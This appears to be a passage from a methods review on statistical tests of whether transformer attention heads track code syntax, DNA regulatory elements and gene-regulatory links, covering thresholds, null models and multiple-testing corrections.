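They also object that a threshold of 0.3 excludes more than 99.5% of attention values. In CodeBERT, only 0.14% of the values are above 0.3, but only another 1.48% are between 0.05 and 0.3, so their own threshold of 0.05 excludes more than 98%. Any such threshold excludes nearly everything in a long snippet, because at most three of a token's weights can exceed 0.3 and at most 19 can exceed 0.05. In a snippet of 500 tokens, at least 99.4% of the weights must be 0.3 or lower, whatever the head attends to.

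Low recall is a better objection, but this cap on the number of large weights also limits recall. A list of 20 numbers has 41 tokens with the same parent, including the commas and brackets. Each token has 40 siblings, so the list contributes 1,640 related pairs, compared with six for `x = y`. A head's recall on the list cannot exceed 7.5% (3/40) at a threshold of 0.3 or 47.5% (19/40) at 0.05. If the head divides its attention evenly among the 40 siblings, each gets 0.025 and recall is zero at both thresholds.

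The F-score also favours low thresholds because choosing more pairs finds more of the related ones, even if the choice is random. In the 50-token snippet, 100 of the 2,450 pairs of different tokens are related, or 4.1%. Ten pairs chosen at random would have an expected F-score of 0.7%, and 60 would have one of 3.1%. The head in the table scores 17 times the chance level at a threshold of 0.3 but 12 times at 0.05, even though its F-score is higher at 0.05. Anand and colleagues do not report a chance level for the F-score.

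### Next-token heads and deep layers

Anand and colleagues also found that the heads with the best precision often attend mainly to the next token. In layer 9 of CodeBERT, the head with the best precision mostly does this, while the head with the best F-score also links tokens that are further apart. Neighbouring tokens often have the same parent in the syntax tree, so a next-token head can have high precision if the researcher counts neighbours as related. Anand and colleagues explain the pattern too strongly when they say that a token is always syntactically related to the next one unless there is a line break. By their own measurements of distance in the tree, `if` and `var1` have different parents in `if var1 == var2:`.

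Wan and colleagues say they exclude them. If they applied that rule throughout, next-token attention cannot explain their 67.25% score, and this part of the criticism applies to Anand and colleagues' version of the test rather than the original.

The two studies also disagree about depth. Wan and colleagues found the best-aligned heads in the last two layers. Anand and colleagues found that in encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, attention covers less of the syntax in the deeper layers. *CAT-probing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which averaged the heads in each layer and used a score that penalises missed pairs, also found a general decline with depth.

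These results are compatible, because a deep head may mark few pairs but get most of them right, giving it high precision and low recall. But even precision does not rise steadily with depth in CodeBERT. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the alignment test on Python at a threshold of 0.3. The best head in layer 2 scored 54.8%, compared with 27% in layer 7 and 37.4% in layer 12.

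Precision at a high threshold reasonably measures what a head's token pairs with the highest attention weights have in common, as long as it is reported with a suitable baseline. Low recall doesn't invalidate that use, but it undermines any claim that attention captures most of a program's syntax.

Measuring how much syntax a model's attention covers requires looking at several heads together. Anand and colleagues report recall of 30–40% for syntactic relations and around 50% for data flow, which links variables whose values depend on one another. These figures are for the single head with the best F-score in each layer, so other heads may cover some of the 60–70% of syntactic relations that it misses.

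Anand and colleagues go further and argue that the models cannot properly follow a program, because keywords such as `if` rarely attend to the variables they depend on. They also found that larger and fine-tuned models cover no more of the syntax than smaller ones, and often less, despite better results on coding benchmarks. They suggest that these models rely on memorised code and shortcuts. The results could also mean that the overlap between one head's attention and the syntax tree is a poor measure of a model's ability.

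Intervening on heads is a more direct way to find out whether they matter. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) identifies heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that connect uses of the same variable. It then uses a variable-completion task to compare the effect of masking the top eight with that of masking eight random heads.

### The same threshold at different lengths

A fixed threshold is also much stricter in a long snippet than in a short one. Suppose a head gives one favoured token 20 times as much weight as each of the others. In a snippet of K tokens, the favoured token gets a weight of 20/(K + 19), which is 0.69 when K = 10 and 0.04 when K = 500. With this same preference, the token's weight exceeds a threshold of 0.3 only in snippets of up to 47 tokens, and a threshold of 0.05 only in snippets of up to 380.

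A simple null model shows how the chance of passing depends on length. Draw the weights uniformly from all possible rows of K non-negative weights that sum to 1. To find how often a given weight exceeds θ, subtract θ from it in every row where it does. The weights in those rows then sum to 1 − θ, so the rows form a copy of the full set, shrunk by a factor of 1 − θ. The set has K − 1 dimensions, because the last weight is fixed by the others, and therefore

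$$P(\alpha_{ij}>\theta)=(1-\theta)^{K-1}.$$

| Tokens in the row | Chance of exceeding 0.3 | Chance of exceeding 0.05 | Threshold with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 63% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 in 100 million | 8% | 0.090 |
| 100 | negligible | 0.6% | 0.045 |
| 500 | negligible | negligible | 0.009 |

A weight above 0.3 is not especially unusual in a row of 10 tokens. In a row of 500, it is strong evidence that the head concentrates its attention, though not necessarily on syntax.

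A threshold can also be so high for the length of the input that some heads can never reach it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the raw scores entering the softmax differ by at most δ, no weight among n tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ at the standard temperature of 1. They measured δ in the language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.69 across heads. For a head with that δ, no weight can exceed about 0.07 for a token near the end of the file, so the head would have no high-attention pairs there at a threshold of 0.3. The largest δ was 14.78, so other heads could still reach the threshold.

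*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a similar dilution at greater lengths. It measures the spread of attention by its entropy, where a value of H is equivalent to an even spread over $e^H$ tokens. In a model with full attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at about 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at about 64,000. The equivalent even spread rose from 85 tokens to nearly 1,200, which is faster than the input grew.

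### A chance level for averages

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, adjust their chance level for context length. They study induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by attending to the token that followed it the first time. Some of their models could read only a few tokens at once, so even random attention could give the right token a large weight. They simulated random attention rows and concluded that, to be above random at the 1% level, attention must reach 0.72 for contexts of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16.

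For a single weight, the formula above gives higher thresholds of 0.78, 0.48 and 0.26. Aoyama and colleagues' thresholds are lower because they apply to a score that averages the attention over every position in the second half of the context. An average varies less than a single weight, so a lower value is already unusual. Averaging independent random rows in this way gives thresholds of roughly 0.68, 0.34 and 0.16, close to the published ones.

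A chance level therefore applies only to the statistic it was calculated for. If a researcher used 0.16 as the threshold for single weights in a context of 16 tokens, about 7% of random weights would pass instead of 1%.

### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

One alternative is to count a fixed proportion of pairs. Chen and colleagues use the top quarter of attention values and the quarter of token pairs that are closest together in an extended syntax tree. Their score divides the number of pairs in both groups by the number in at least one. If attention had no relation to the tree, about 1/16 of all pairs would be in both groups and 7/16 in at least one, so the expected score is 1/7, or about 14%, for input of any length. However, most of the pairs in the top quarter have small weights, since fewer than 2% of CodeBERT's individual attention values exceed 0.05.

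Another option is to use no threshold. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention from the text. To compare the predicted and real weights, they add up the smaller of the two for every pair of tokens and divide by the sum of the larger ones. For GPT-2, the best program for each head scored 69% on average, well above baselines that spread attention evenly or give it to random tokens. If both sets of weights sum to 1 for each token, a score of 69% means that about 82% of the predicted attention matches the real attention.

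The same measure could compare a head with a target that divides each token's attention evenly among its siblings. The head that attends evenly to all 40 siblings in the list would then score 100% instead of having zero recall. But a head that gives all its attention to one of those siblings would score only about 1%, although its alignment score would be 100%. Even without a threshold, the researcher still has to decide whether a head should find one related token or all of them.

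### Weights scaled by vector size

All these measures use the attention weight alone, but a token's contribution to a head's output also depends on the vector the head computes from that token. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Saad and Sharma multiplied each of CodeBERT's weights by the length of its vector and repeated the alignment test. The scaled weights gave the best scores in the layers with clearly reported results.

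| Layer | Raw weights | Scaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Scaling usually raised the score, often by a lot, and reduced the influence of the start and end markers. In layer 1, the scaled score was 2.6 times the raw one. A researcher who uses only raw weights may therefore overlook heads that follow syntax in the early layers.

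The size of the improvement is uncertain because the effective threshold also changed. Scaled weights do not sum to 1, so Saad and Sharma rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and kept the threshold at 0.3. Whether a pair passes now depends on the largest value in the map. If the largest scaled weights are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, none exceeds 0.3, but dividing by 0.10 turns them into 1, 0.8 and 0.5, which all pass. In another map, one extreme value could push nearly everything else below the threshold, leaving a few pairs with high precision. Taking the same number of top pairs from the raw and scaled weights, as Rao and colleagues did when they ranked predicted contacts, would show how much of the improvement comes from the vectors.

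## Genes and regulatory regions in DNA: counting tests, and labels that come in blocks

Labels on a genome mark continuous stretches of DNA, whereas labels on a program can connect tokens that are far apart. A gene contains exons, which remain in the finished RNA copy, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out. Promoters, which lie at the start of a gene, and enhancers, which can act from a distance, control when the gene is active. Both contain sites where proteins called transcription factors bind. If one token belongs to an enhancer, its neighbours usually do too, so a test that treats every token as independent evidence gives p-values that are far too small.

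DNA studies also test many heads for many kinds of element in several models, so researchers have to decide which tests a correction should cover.

### Nine elements and up to 640 heads

In *Nucleotide Transformer*, Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained DNA models to predict hidden pieces of sequence, much as BERT predicts hidden words. Each token is a run of six bases, the letters of DNA, so a sequence of 6,000 bases has about 1,000 tokens. They analysed attention in four models, two with 480 heads and two with 640. The Multispecies 2.5B and 1000G 2.5B models each have 2.5 billion parameters. The first was trained on the genomes of 850 species and the second on 3,202 human genomes.

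*Nucleotide Transformer* tests nine kinds of element, using about 10,000 human sequences that contain each kind. It uses the same attention threshold of 0.3 and the same two-proportion z-test as Vig and colleagues, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads in the model. Its supplement gives the number of significant heads for the two larger models.

| Element | Average share of the sequence | Multispecies 2.5B | 1000G 2.5B |
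|---|---|---|---|
| Intron | 11.1% | 117 | 61 |
| Transcription-factor binding site | 6.4% | 74 | 45 |
| Exon | 3.2% | 72 | 40 |
| Untranslated region at the gene's end (3′ UTR) | 4.3% | 51 | 54 |
| Promoter | 9.8% | 50 | 55 |
| Open chromatin (loosely packed DNA) | 6.2% | 44 | 40 |
| Untranslated region at the gene's start (5′ UTR) | 2.0% | 42 | 33 |
| Enhancer | 11.1% | 36 | 28 |
| CTCF binding site | 7.4% | 35 | 32 |

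CTCF is a protein that helps fold DNA inside the nucleus. The 1000G model has fewer significant enhancer heads than the Multispecies model, but its best head scores nearly 100%.

The counts are hard to compare between elements, because a common element reaches significance with a smaller relative excess over the background. A head with 10,000 high-attention pairs passes for introns at a score of 12.3%, or 1.11 times the background, and for exons at 3.8%, or 1.21 times.

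Two features of the dataset prevent errors that affect other studies. All the sequences have the same length, so long ones do not get extra weight in the background frequency. Dalla-Torre and colleagues also placed each element at a random position within its sequence, so always attending to the same place does little to help a head match the element. Otherwise a head could match promoter elements partly by position, because they tend to lie at typical distances from the point where transcription begins. *Explainability in transformer models for functional genomics* reported heads specialised for transcription-factor binding sites in a model that detects these starting points, and found that both sequence and position influence attention.

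A head that attends only to the middle of the sequence may still score above the background rate. An enhancer of 111 tokens that has to fit inside a 1,000-token sequence can start in 890 places, and 111 of those cover any given token near the middle. The head would therefore score 12.5%, compared with a background of 11.1%.

### How few pairs are enough?

Dalla-Torre and colleagues do not describe a minimum number of high-attention pairs or a shuffled baseline for the attention scores. They used untrained networks as a control when they measured how well the models predict labels, but not in the attention analysis.

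Without a minimum, very sparse heads can pass. Suppose a head has only two high-attention pairs in the whole dataset and both end in enhancers. Its score is 100%, and the z-test gives

$$z\approx\frac{1-0.111}{\sqrt{0.111\times0.889/2}}\approx 4.0,$$

which is above the 3.78 needed for 640 heads. The exact probability of two hits in two independent draws is 0.111², or about 1.2%. An exact test would require at least five pairs, all of them hits. The near-100% enhancer head may have thousands of high-attention pairs, but the score alone does not show this.

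Vig and colleagues calculate the score by pooling the pairs from all sequences before dividing, whereas Dalla-Torre and colleagues define it as the average of the proportions in each sequence. Suppose a head has one high-attention pair in one sequence, which ends in an exon, and 99 in another, none of which do. The average is 50%, but the pooled score is 1%. The z-test is designed for the pooled score. If the average were used instead, this head would be about 27 standard errors above the background, even though only one of its 100 high-attention pairs ends in an exon.

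The stated background frequency may be slightly too low. The supplement gives it as a share of the sequence's length. If this means a share of bases, it is an underestimate, because a token counts as part of an element if any of its six bases is in it. The average 5′ UTR is about 119 bases long, enough to fill 19.9 tokens, but it overlaps 20.7 on average because its ends rarely match token boundaries. A head that attends at random would then score 2.07% against a stated background of 1.99%. With a million high-attention pairs, z would be about 5.7, and the head would pass the test.

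### Which tests belong together?

A researcher who uses the Bonferroni correction has to decide which tests to count. The right set, which statisticians call a family, depends on the claim being made.

| Claim | Tests | Cut-off for p | Required z |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model has a head that tracks exons | 640 | 0.000078 | 3.78 |
| This model has a head that tracks at least one of the nine elements | 5,760 | 0.0000087 | 4.30 |
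| At least one of the four models has such a head | 20,160 | 0.0000025 | 4.57 |

Dalla-Torre and colleagues corrected separately for each element in each model, the smallest family of tests, so the 5% limit on the chance of a false positive applies only within each family. If no head tracked anything and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 37% across the nine elements in one model and 84% across all four models.

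Correcting over wider families of tests would make little difference to the published counts. If the p-values are valid, correcting over the smallest family allows an average of at most 0.05 false positives per element, or 0.45 over nine elements, while the Multispecies model has 521 significant results. The choice of family matters more when a claim rests on one surprising head found by searching every element and model.

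Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced articles, prepositions or punctuation in a text with newlines and measured the damage to the model's prediction of a later word. They corrected for about 63 tests, which matches three categories of token at 21 distances. This family of tests does not extend across the models they compared. They also found that repeat runs with the same settings gave average effects that differed by up to a factor of two. Correcting for the number of tests does not address this source of error.

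Choices that a paper doesn't mention can also increase the number of tests to correct for. A researcher who tries three thresholds and reports the best result for each head has run three times as many tests.

### Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Two common alternatives to Bonferroni sort the p-values and relax the cut-off as they go down the list. Suppose five heads have the p-values below, and the significance level is 0.05.

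| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first head.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on. At the first failure the method stops and treats that head and every later one as not significant, whatever its p-value. Here 0.004 and 0.012 pass but 0.035 fails against 0.0167, so two heads are significant.

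Like Bonferroni, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. To see why, suppose that $m_0$ of the $m$ heads are unrelated to the property. When the method first accepts one of these, it has already accepted at most the $m-m_0$ heads that are related to the property. At least $m_0$ heads have not yet been accepted, so the cut-off at that step is at most $0.05/m_0$. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $m_0$ unrelated heads has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

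Holm's method never accepts fewer heads than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. But the gain is small when most heads fail. After accepting 117 of 640 heads, Holm's cut-off is 0.05/523, which lowers the required z from 3.78 to 3.73.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and accepts every head up to that rank. In the example, the fourth p-value passes because 0.038 is below 0.04, so the procedure accepts four heads. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.035 is above its own cut-off of 0.03.

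This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version that holds under any form of dependence divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 7 for 640 heads.

Holm's method suits a search that ends in a claim about a particular head, because one false positive would make the claim wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a count of heads or a list of candidates for further experiments, because a few mistakes among 100 heads do little harm there.

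The choice of family has a different effect on the false discovery rate. Suppose a researcher pools 640 tests for introns with 640 for CTCF sites, and 120 heads clearly track introns while none tracks CTCF sites. The many intron discoveries raise the pooled cut-off to about 0.005, so about three CTCF heads pass by chance, along with two or three false intron heads. Less than 5% of the combined list is false, as intended, but every CTCF head on it is a false positive. If the report discusses each element separately, the researcher should run the procedure separately for each one.

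### One enhancer, a hundred labelled tokens

All these procedures require valid p-values, which are harder to get when labels come in blocks. An average enhancer in the dataset covers about 111 consecutive tokens, and an average exon about 32.

Suppose a head has 50 high-attention pairs in one 1,000-token sequence, and they end at 50 neighbouring tokens, all inside a 111-token enhancer. Shuffling the labels token by token scatters the 111 enhancer labels across the sequence. The chance that all 50 targets receive one is below 1 in 10⁵⁰.

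But a real enhancer is one continuous block, and the head has attended to one region that happens to lie inside it. If the enhancer keeps its length and can start at any of the 1,000 positions, wrapping around at the end, 62 of those starting positions make it cover the whole attended region. The chance of 50 hits out of 50 is therefore 6.2%.

Both shuffles give the same average score, the background frequency, but they differ in how much the score varies around it. The row shuffle of Vig and colleagues has the same fault as the token-by-token shuffle.

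If a head placed 50 such pairs inside the enhancer in five separate sequences, the chance of this happening with randomly placed enhancers would be 0.062⁵, or about one in a million.

### Sliding the labels

The circular shift is a null model based on this reasoning. It keeps the attention fixed and slides all the labels along the sequence by the same random distance. Labels that run off one end reappear at the other. The lengths of the blocks and the gaps between them stay the same.

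As an example, suppose an exon covers tokens 5 to 8 of a 12-token sequence. A head has eight high-attention pairs, of which three end at token 6, three at token 7, one at token 8 and one at token 11. Seven of the eight end in the exon, so the head scores 87.5%. Sliding the exon to each possible starting point gives these counts.

| Exon starts at token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
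|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ending in the exon | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **7** | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the 12 placements, including the real one, give at least seven hits, so the p-value is 2/12, or 0.17. The other methods make the evidence for the same head look much stronger.

| Method | What it treats as independent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test | Each high-attention pair | 0.0026 |
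| Token-by-token label shuffle | The label of each token | 0.034 |
| Circular shift | The position of the exon | 0.17 |

The label shuffle is better than the binomial test because it accounts for three pairs ending at token 6 succeeding or failing together. Only the circular shift also accounts for tokens 6 and 7 being likely to share a label.

A single sequence of 12 tokens cannot give a p-value below 1/12. With many sequences, the researcher draws a separate random shift for each one, recalculates the head's score over the whole dataset, and repeats this many times. A Bonferroni cut-off for 640 heads requires at least 12,799 repetitions. If the researcher uses the same shift for every head within a sequence, they can use the maxT method instead of Bonferroni.

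Wrapping around can cut a block in two, as it does in three of the 12 placements above. If real elements always lie whole within the sequence, it is better to allow only the nine placements that keep the exon in one piece, which gives a p-value of 2/9, or 0.22.

### Letters that give a promoter away

The circular shift preserves the lengths and spacing of the labelled blocks but moves them onto different DNA. Promoters are often rich in the bases G and C. A head that attends to any GC-rich DNA would therefore score higher on the real promoter labels than on labels shifted into ordinary regions, even if it didn't recognise promoters.

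*MINTS*, an open-source analysis from April 2026, shows how well base composition alone can distinguish real elements from control sequences. It trained probes on the internal activity of DNABERT-2, another DNA model, and measured how often they ranked a real element above a control, where 0.5 is chance. A second classifier used only the proportion of G and C in each sequence.

| Task | Probe on the model | GC content alone |
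|---|---|---|
| Promoters with a TATA box (a common promoter motif) | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| Other promoters | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Splice donors (where an intron begins) | 0.895 | 0.656 |
| Splice acceptors (where an intron ends) | 0.885 | 0.636 |

For promoters, GC content alone does nearly as well as the model. It explains much less of the result for splice sites. These results come from probes rather than attention, but GC content could also explain why a head appears to track promoters. One remedy is to slide the labels only to places with similar GC content, which combines the circular shift with a matched null.

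The same analysis looked for heads that track the short DNA motif that CTCF binds, using 51,249 sequences. In DNABERT-2, the strongest correlation between a head's query–key scores and the motif was 0.30. With 1.84 million tokens, the p-value was practically zero, but the correlation was below the 0.5 that *MINTS* required. *MINTS* also required a head to give motif tokens twice as much attention as an equal number of background tokens, and no head did. The highest ratio was 1.31 in DNABERT-2 and 1.0001 in a 100-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer.

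This is consistent with the 35 significant CTCF heads in the Multispecies model. That model is 25 times larger, and its labels cover about 440 bases on average, many times the length of the motif. A significant result also requires only some excess over the background, whereas *MINTS* required a large one.

### Annotations in three genomic models

Researchers in Toronto used correlations instead of an attention threshold in *What Do Genomic Transformers Attend To?* (2025), later retitled *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*. They studied DNABERT, Nucleotide Transformer and scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. For each head, they correlated the attention on each token with curated biological annotations, then had GPT-4 summarise what the head attends to. They tracked these associations from random starting weights through general training to further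 training on specific tasks.

They report that heads acquire biologically meaningful associations during general training, before any training on labels, and that these associations change when the models learn a particular task. In a DNABERT model trained to recognise TATA promoters, some heads had positive associations with biological features and others had negative ones.

A correlation doesn't require a threshold, but it is still affected by blocks. When attention and labels both come in long stretches, a few chance overlaps can produce a sizeable correlation, and counting every token as an observation makes it look more certain than it is. The circular shift works here too, with the correlation in place of the alignment score. The GPT-4 summaries are useful descriptions but not a test, because a language model can write a plausible summary of chance associations.

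The study also found that how easily heads can be interpreted depends on how the model divides DNA into tokens. DNABERT's tokens are overlapping runs of bases. When the runs are six bases long, each base belongs to six tokens, and an exon of 190 bases touches 195 tokens, compared with about 32 in Nucleotide Transformer. The same DNA therefore gives about six times as many apparent observations. DNABERT-2's tokens vary in length and do not overlap. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* found no distinct regions of high attention in DNABERT-2 after training it on yeast DNA, so a method that had used such regions to find motifs in DNABERT did not work.

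The Toronto researchers' strongest control was to disable heads with strong biological associations and compare the effect with that of disabling uninformative heads in the same layers. Disabling the associated heads hurt the models' performance more. Since the comparison was within layers, the difference can't be due to the associated heads being in more important layers. They might still matter more because their attention is more concentrated, regardless of what they attend to. Comparing them with equally concentrated heads that have no biological association would test this.

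## Gene regulation in single-cell models: a real signal with a simpler explanation

Some genes control others, often by producing a transcription factor that raises or lowers the activity of its target genes. Researchers have tried to read these links from the attention of models trained on gene activity in single cells. In a broad test, attention recovered known links better than chance. But adding attention to three simple statistics about each gene did not improve predictions of which genes respond to a change in another gene.

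### Genes as tokens

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes in one cell. In scGPT, each gene is a token with an expression value, and the model learns by predicting hidden values from the rest of the cell. Geneformer lists a cell's genes from most to least expressed and learns by predicting hidden genes in the list. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* explains that attention is read as regulation because, if a model has learned that gene A regulates gene B, the attention weight from A to B should be high.

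Researchers usually average the attention weights first. According to *scPRINT*, the scGPT method averages attention over cells and over the heads of the last layer, then compares normal cells with cells in which an experiment has altered a gene. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* gives an example in which the 20 most influenced genes are compared with the known targets of the transcription factor BHLHE40.

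Genes can be active together (co-expressed) without regulating each other. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* gives three reasons: the genes may share a regulator, respond to the same signal, or be typical of the same kind of cell. All of these patterns help a model fill in hidden genes.

Some genes may also respond to almost any disturbance. *Central Dogma Transformer II* ranked 2,361 genes by their attention weight for the gene GFI1B, and again by the size of an experimental effect. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes, when about four would be expected by chance. The test used assumes that every gene is equally likely to appear in either list. If highly variable genes receive high attention weights and also respond to most experiments, the lists would overlap even if the attention had nothing to do with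 GFI1B.

### Two tasks and one measure

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested scGPT and Geneformer on two tasks. The first was to recover known regulatory links, mainly from TRRUST, a curated database of transcription factors and their targets. The second was to predict which genes change expression when an experiment lowers or raises another gene's activity.

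The main experiment lowered the activity of 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 cells of the K562 leukaemia line. Kendiukhov could evaluate Geneformer's attention for 280 of these changes. A second dataset, from the retinal cell line RPE1, supplied another 1,251.

In some analyses, Kendiukhov kept only the highest-scoring pairs, such as the top 100 targets of each gene. Most of the results use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

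When true cases are rare, a ranking with a high AUROC can still have little practical use. On kidney data, scGPT's attention reached an AUROC of 0.93, but only 51 of about 3.7 million gene pairs were known links. At that AUROC, about 260,000 other pairs rank above the average known link.

### A ranking that ignores which gene changed

For the prediction task, Kendiukhov compared attention with the correlation between two genes' expression and with three statistics about the candidate gene alone: its variance, mean expression and dropout rate (how often the measurement fails to detect it).

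| Score used to rank genes | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The three gene statistics rank the candidates in the same order whichever gene the experiment altered, yet they still perform best. Highly variable and highly expressed genes are easier to detect as changed, whatever caused the change.

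How attention compares with correlation depends on the data. In K562, the two did not differ significantly at layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain data, but attention at layer 15 scored 0.04 higher than correlation. When the experiment raised gene activity instead of lowering it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

Attention's best result is in RPE1, though the size of its lead over correlation depends on which genes are candidates. The RPE1 analysis used 3,309 genes, compared with 2,000 in K562. Kendiukhov repeated it with the 2,000 most variable genes, which left 418 of the experimental changes. On those 418 changes, cutting the gene set moved attention from 0.024 behind correlation to 0.168 ahead, mostly because correlation got worse.

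### Incremental value

A score can predict well on its own and still add nothing to what simpler statistics already provide. To test for this, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression with and without the attention score. In symbols, if $p_{ij}$ is the probability that gene j changes when the experiment alters gene i, the full model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=b_0+b_1V_j+b_2M_j+b_3D_j+c\,s_{ij}.$$

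$V_j$, $M_j$ and $D_j$ are the variance, mean expression and dropout rate of gene j, and $s_{ij}$ is the attention score for the pair. The simpler model leaves out the attention term. The incremental value of attention is the difference between the two models' AUROCs on experimental changes not used to fit the regression.

| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with gene statistics only | 0.895 | 0.942 |
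| Change after adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change after adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

For attention in K562, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.001 to 0.000, so even a small gain is unlikely. Results were similar with more flexible models and harder data splits. In RPE1, attention beat correlation because it was a better proxy for the gene statistics, and the advantage disappears once the regression includes those statistics directly.

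Neither a background frequency nor shuffled attention would have revealed this. A head that always gives its largest weights to the most variable genes would score well above both baselines, because those genes respond to many experiments. The possible cysteine head in proteins has a similar problem, but here the simpler explanation is a gene's variability, which can be calculated from the expression data without a model.

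To check that the method could detect a real effect, Kendiukhov simulated data with a known regulatory network. Adding the pairwise score then raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. However, the simulation gave every gene the same variance, so variance could not reveal the targets. The simulation shows that the method finds pairwise information when variance is no help, which is easier than improving on a real baseline of 0.895.

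### Co-expression is not the whole explanation

The preprint's title says that attention captures co-expression. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), has a title that fits the results better. It drops that wording and says instead that attention adds nothing over gene-level features for predicting the targets of an experimental change.

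Attention partly follows co-expression. According to Kendiukhov's supplement, the correlation between the two is 0.31 to 0.42, so co-expression accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in attention. Attention also recovers known links better, with an AUROC of 0.75 in layer 15 of Geneformer compared with 0.65 for co-expression. Controlling for co-expression leaves 97% of attention's association with known links. In a separate check, attention in the last layer ranked known targets above other genes more often than chance for all nine transcription factors tested, each of which had at least four known targets.

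A different control removes much more of the signal. When Kendiukhov subtracted the part of layer 13's attention that expression statistics could predict, the attention's AUROC for known links in K562 fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The same adjustment lowered correlation's AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.62. The properties of individual genes therefore seem to explain more of attention's success than co-expression between pairs does.

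Attention may still contain information about regulation even if it does not improve the predictions. A transcription factor may act directly on a gene while feedback elsewhere in the cell cancels most of the effect, so the gene hardly changes in the experiment. Regulatory information may also exist outside the attention weights. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* reports some in the internal state that passes from layer to layer, while *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which separated that state into features, found very little.

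### Rewiring the network without changing its hubs

Another simple explanation for the recovery of known links is that some transcription factors have far more known targets than others. In one of Kendiukhov's datasets, the factor GATA1 alone supplied 18 of the 61 known links. A score that rates every pair that includes this factor highly would do well without distinguishing GATA1's targets from other genes.

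A degree-preserving null controls for this. It randomly rewires the known network while keeping each gene's number of links (its degree), then recalculates the AUROC using the same scores.

Suppose three transcription factors, A, B and C, can each regulate two genes, D and E. A regulates both, B regulates D, and C regulates E. The only possible rewiring swaps the targets of B and C.

| Pair | Real network | Rewired network | Hub score | Specific score |
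|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | Link | Link | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A → E | Link | Link | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B → D | Link | None | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C → E | Link | None | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B → E | None | Link | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C → D | None | Link | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Four links and two non-links give eight comparisons. With the hub score, A's two links score higher in four of them and the other four are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. Rewiring leaves it at 0.75, so A's extra links explain the whole result. The specific score gets 1.0 on the real network and 0.5 on the rewired one, because it also depends on which targets B and C have. Shuffling the link labels freely among the six pairs would give both scores an average of 0.5, which would make the hub score look informative.

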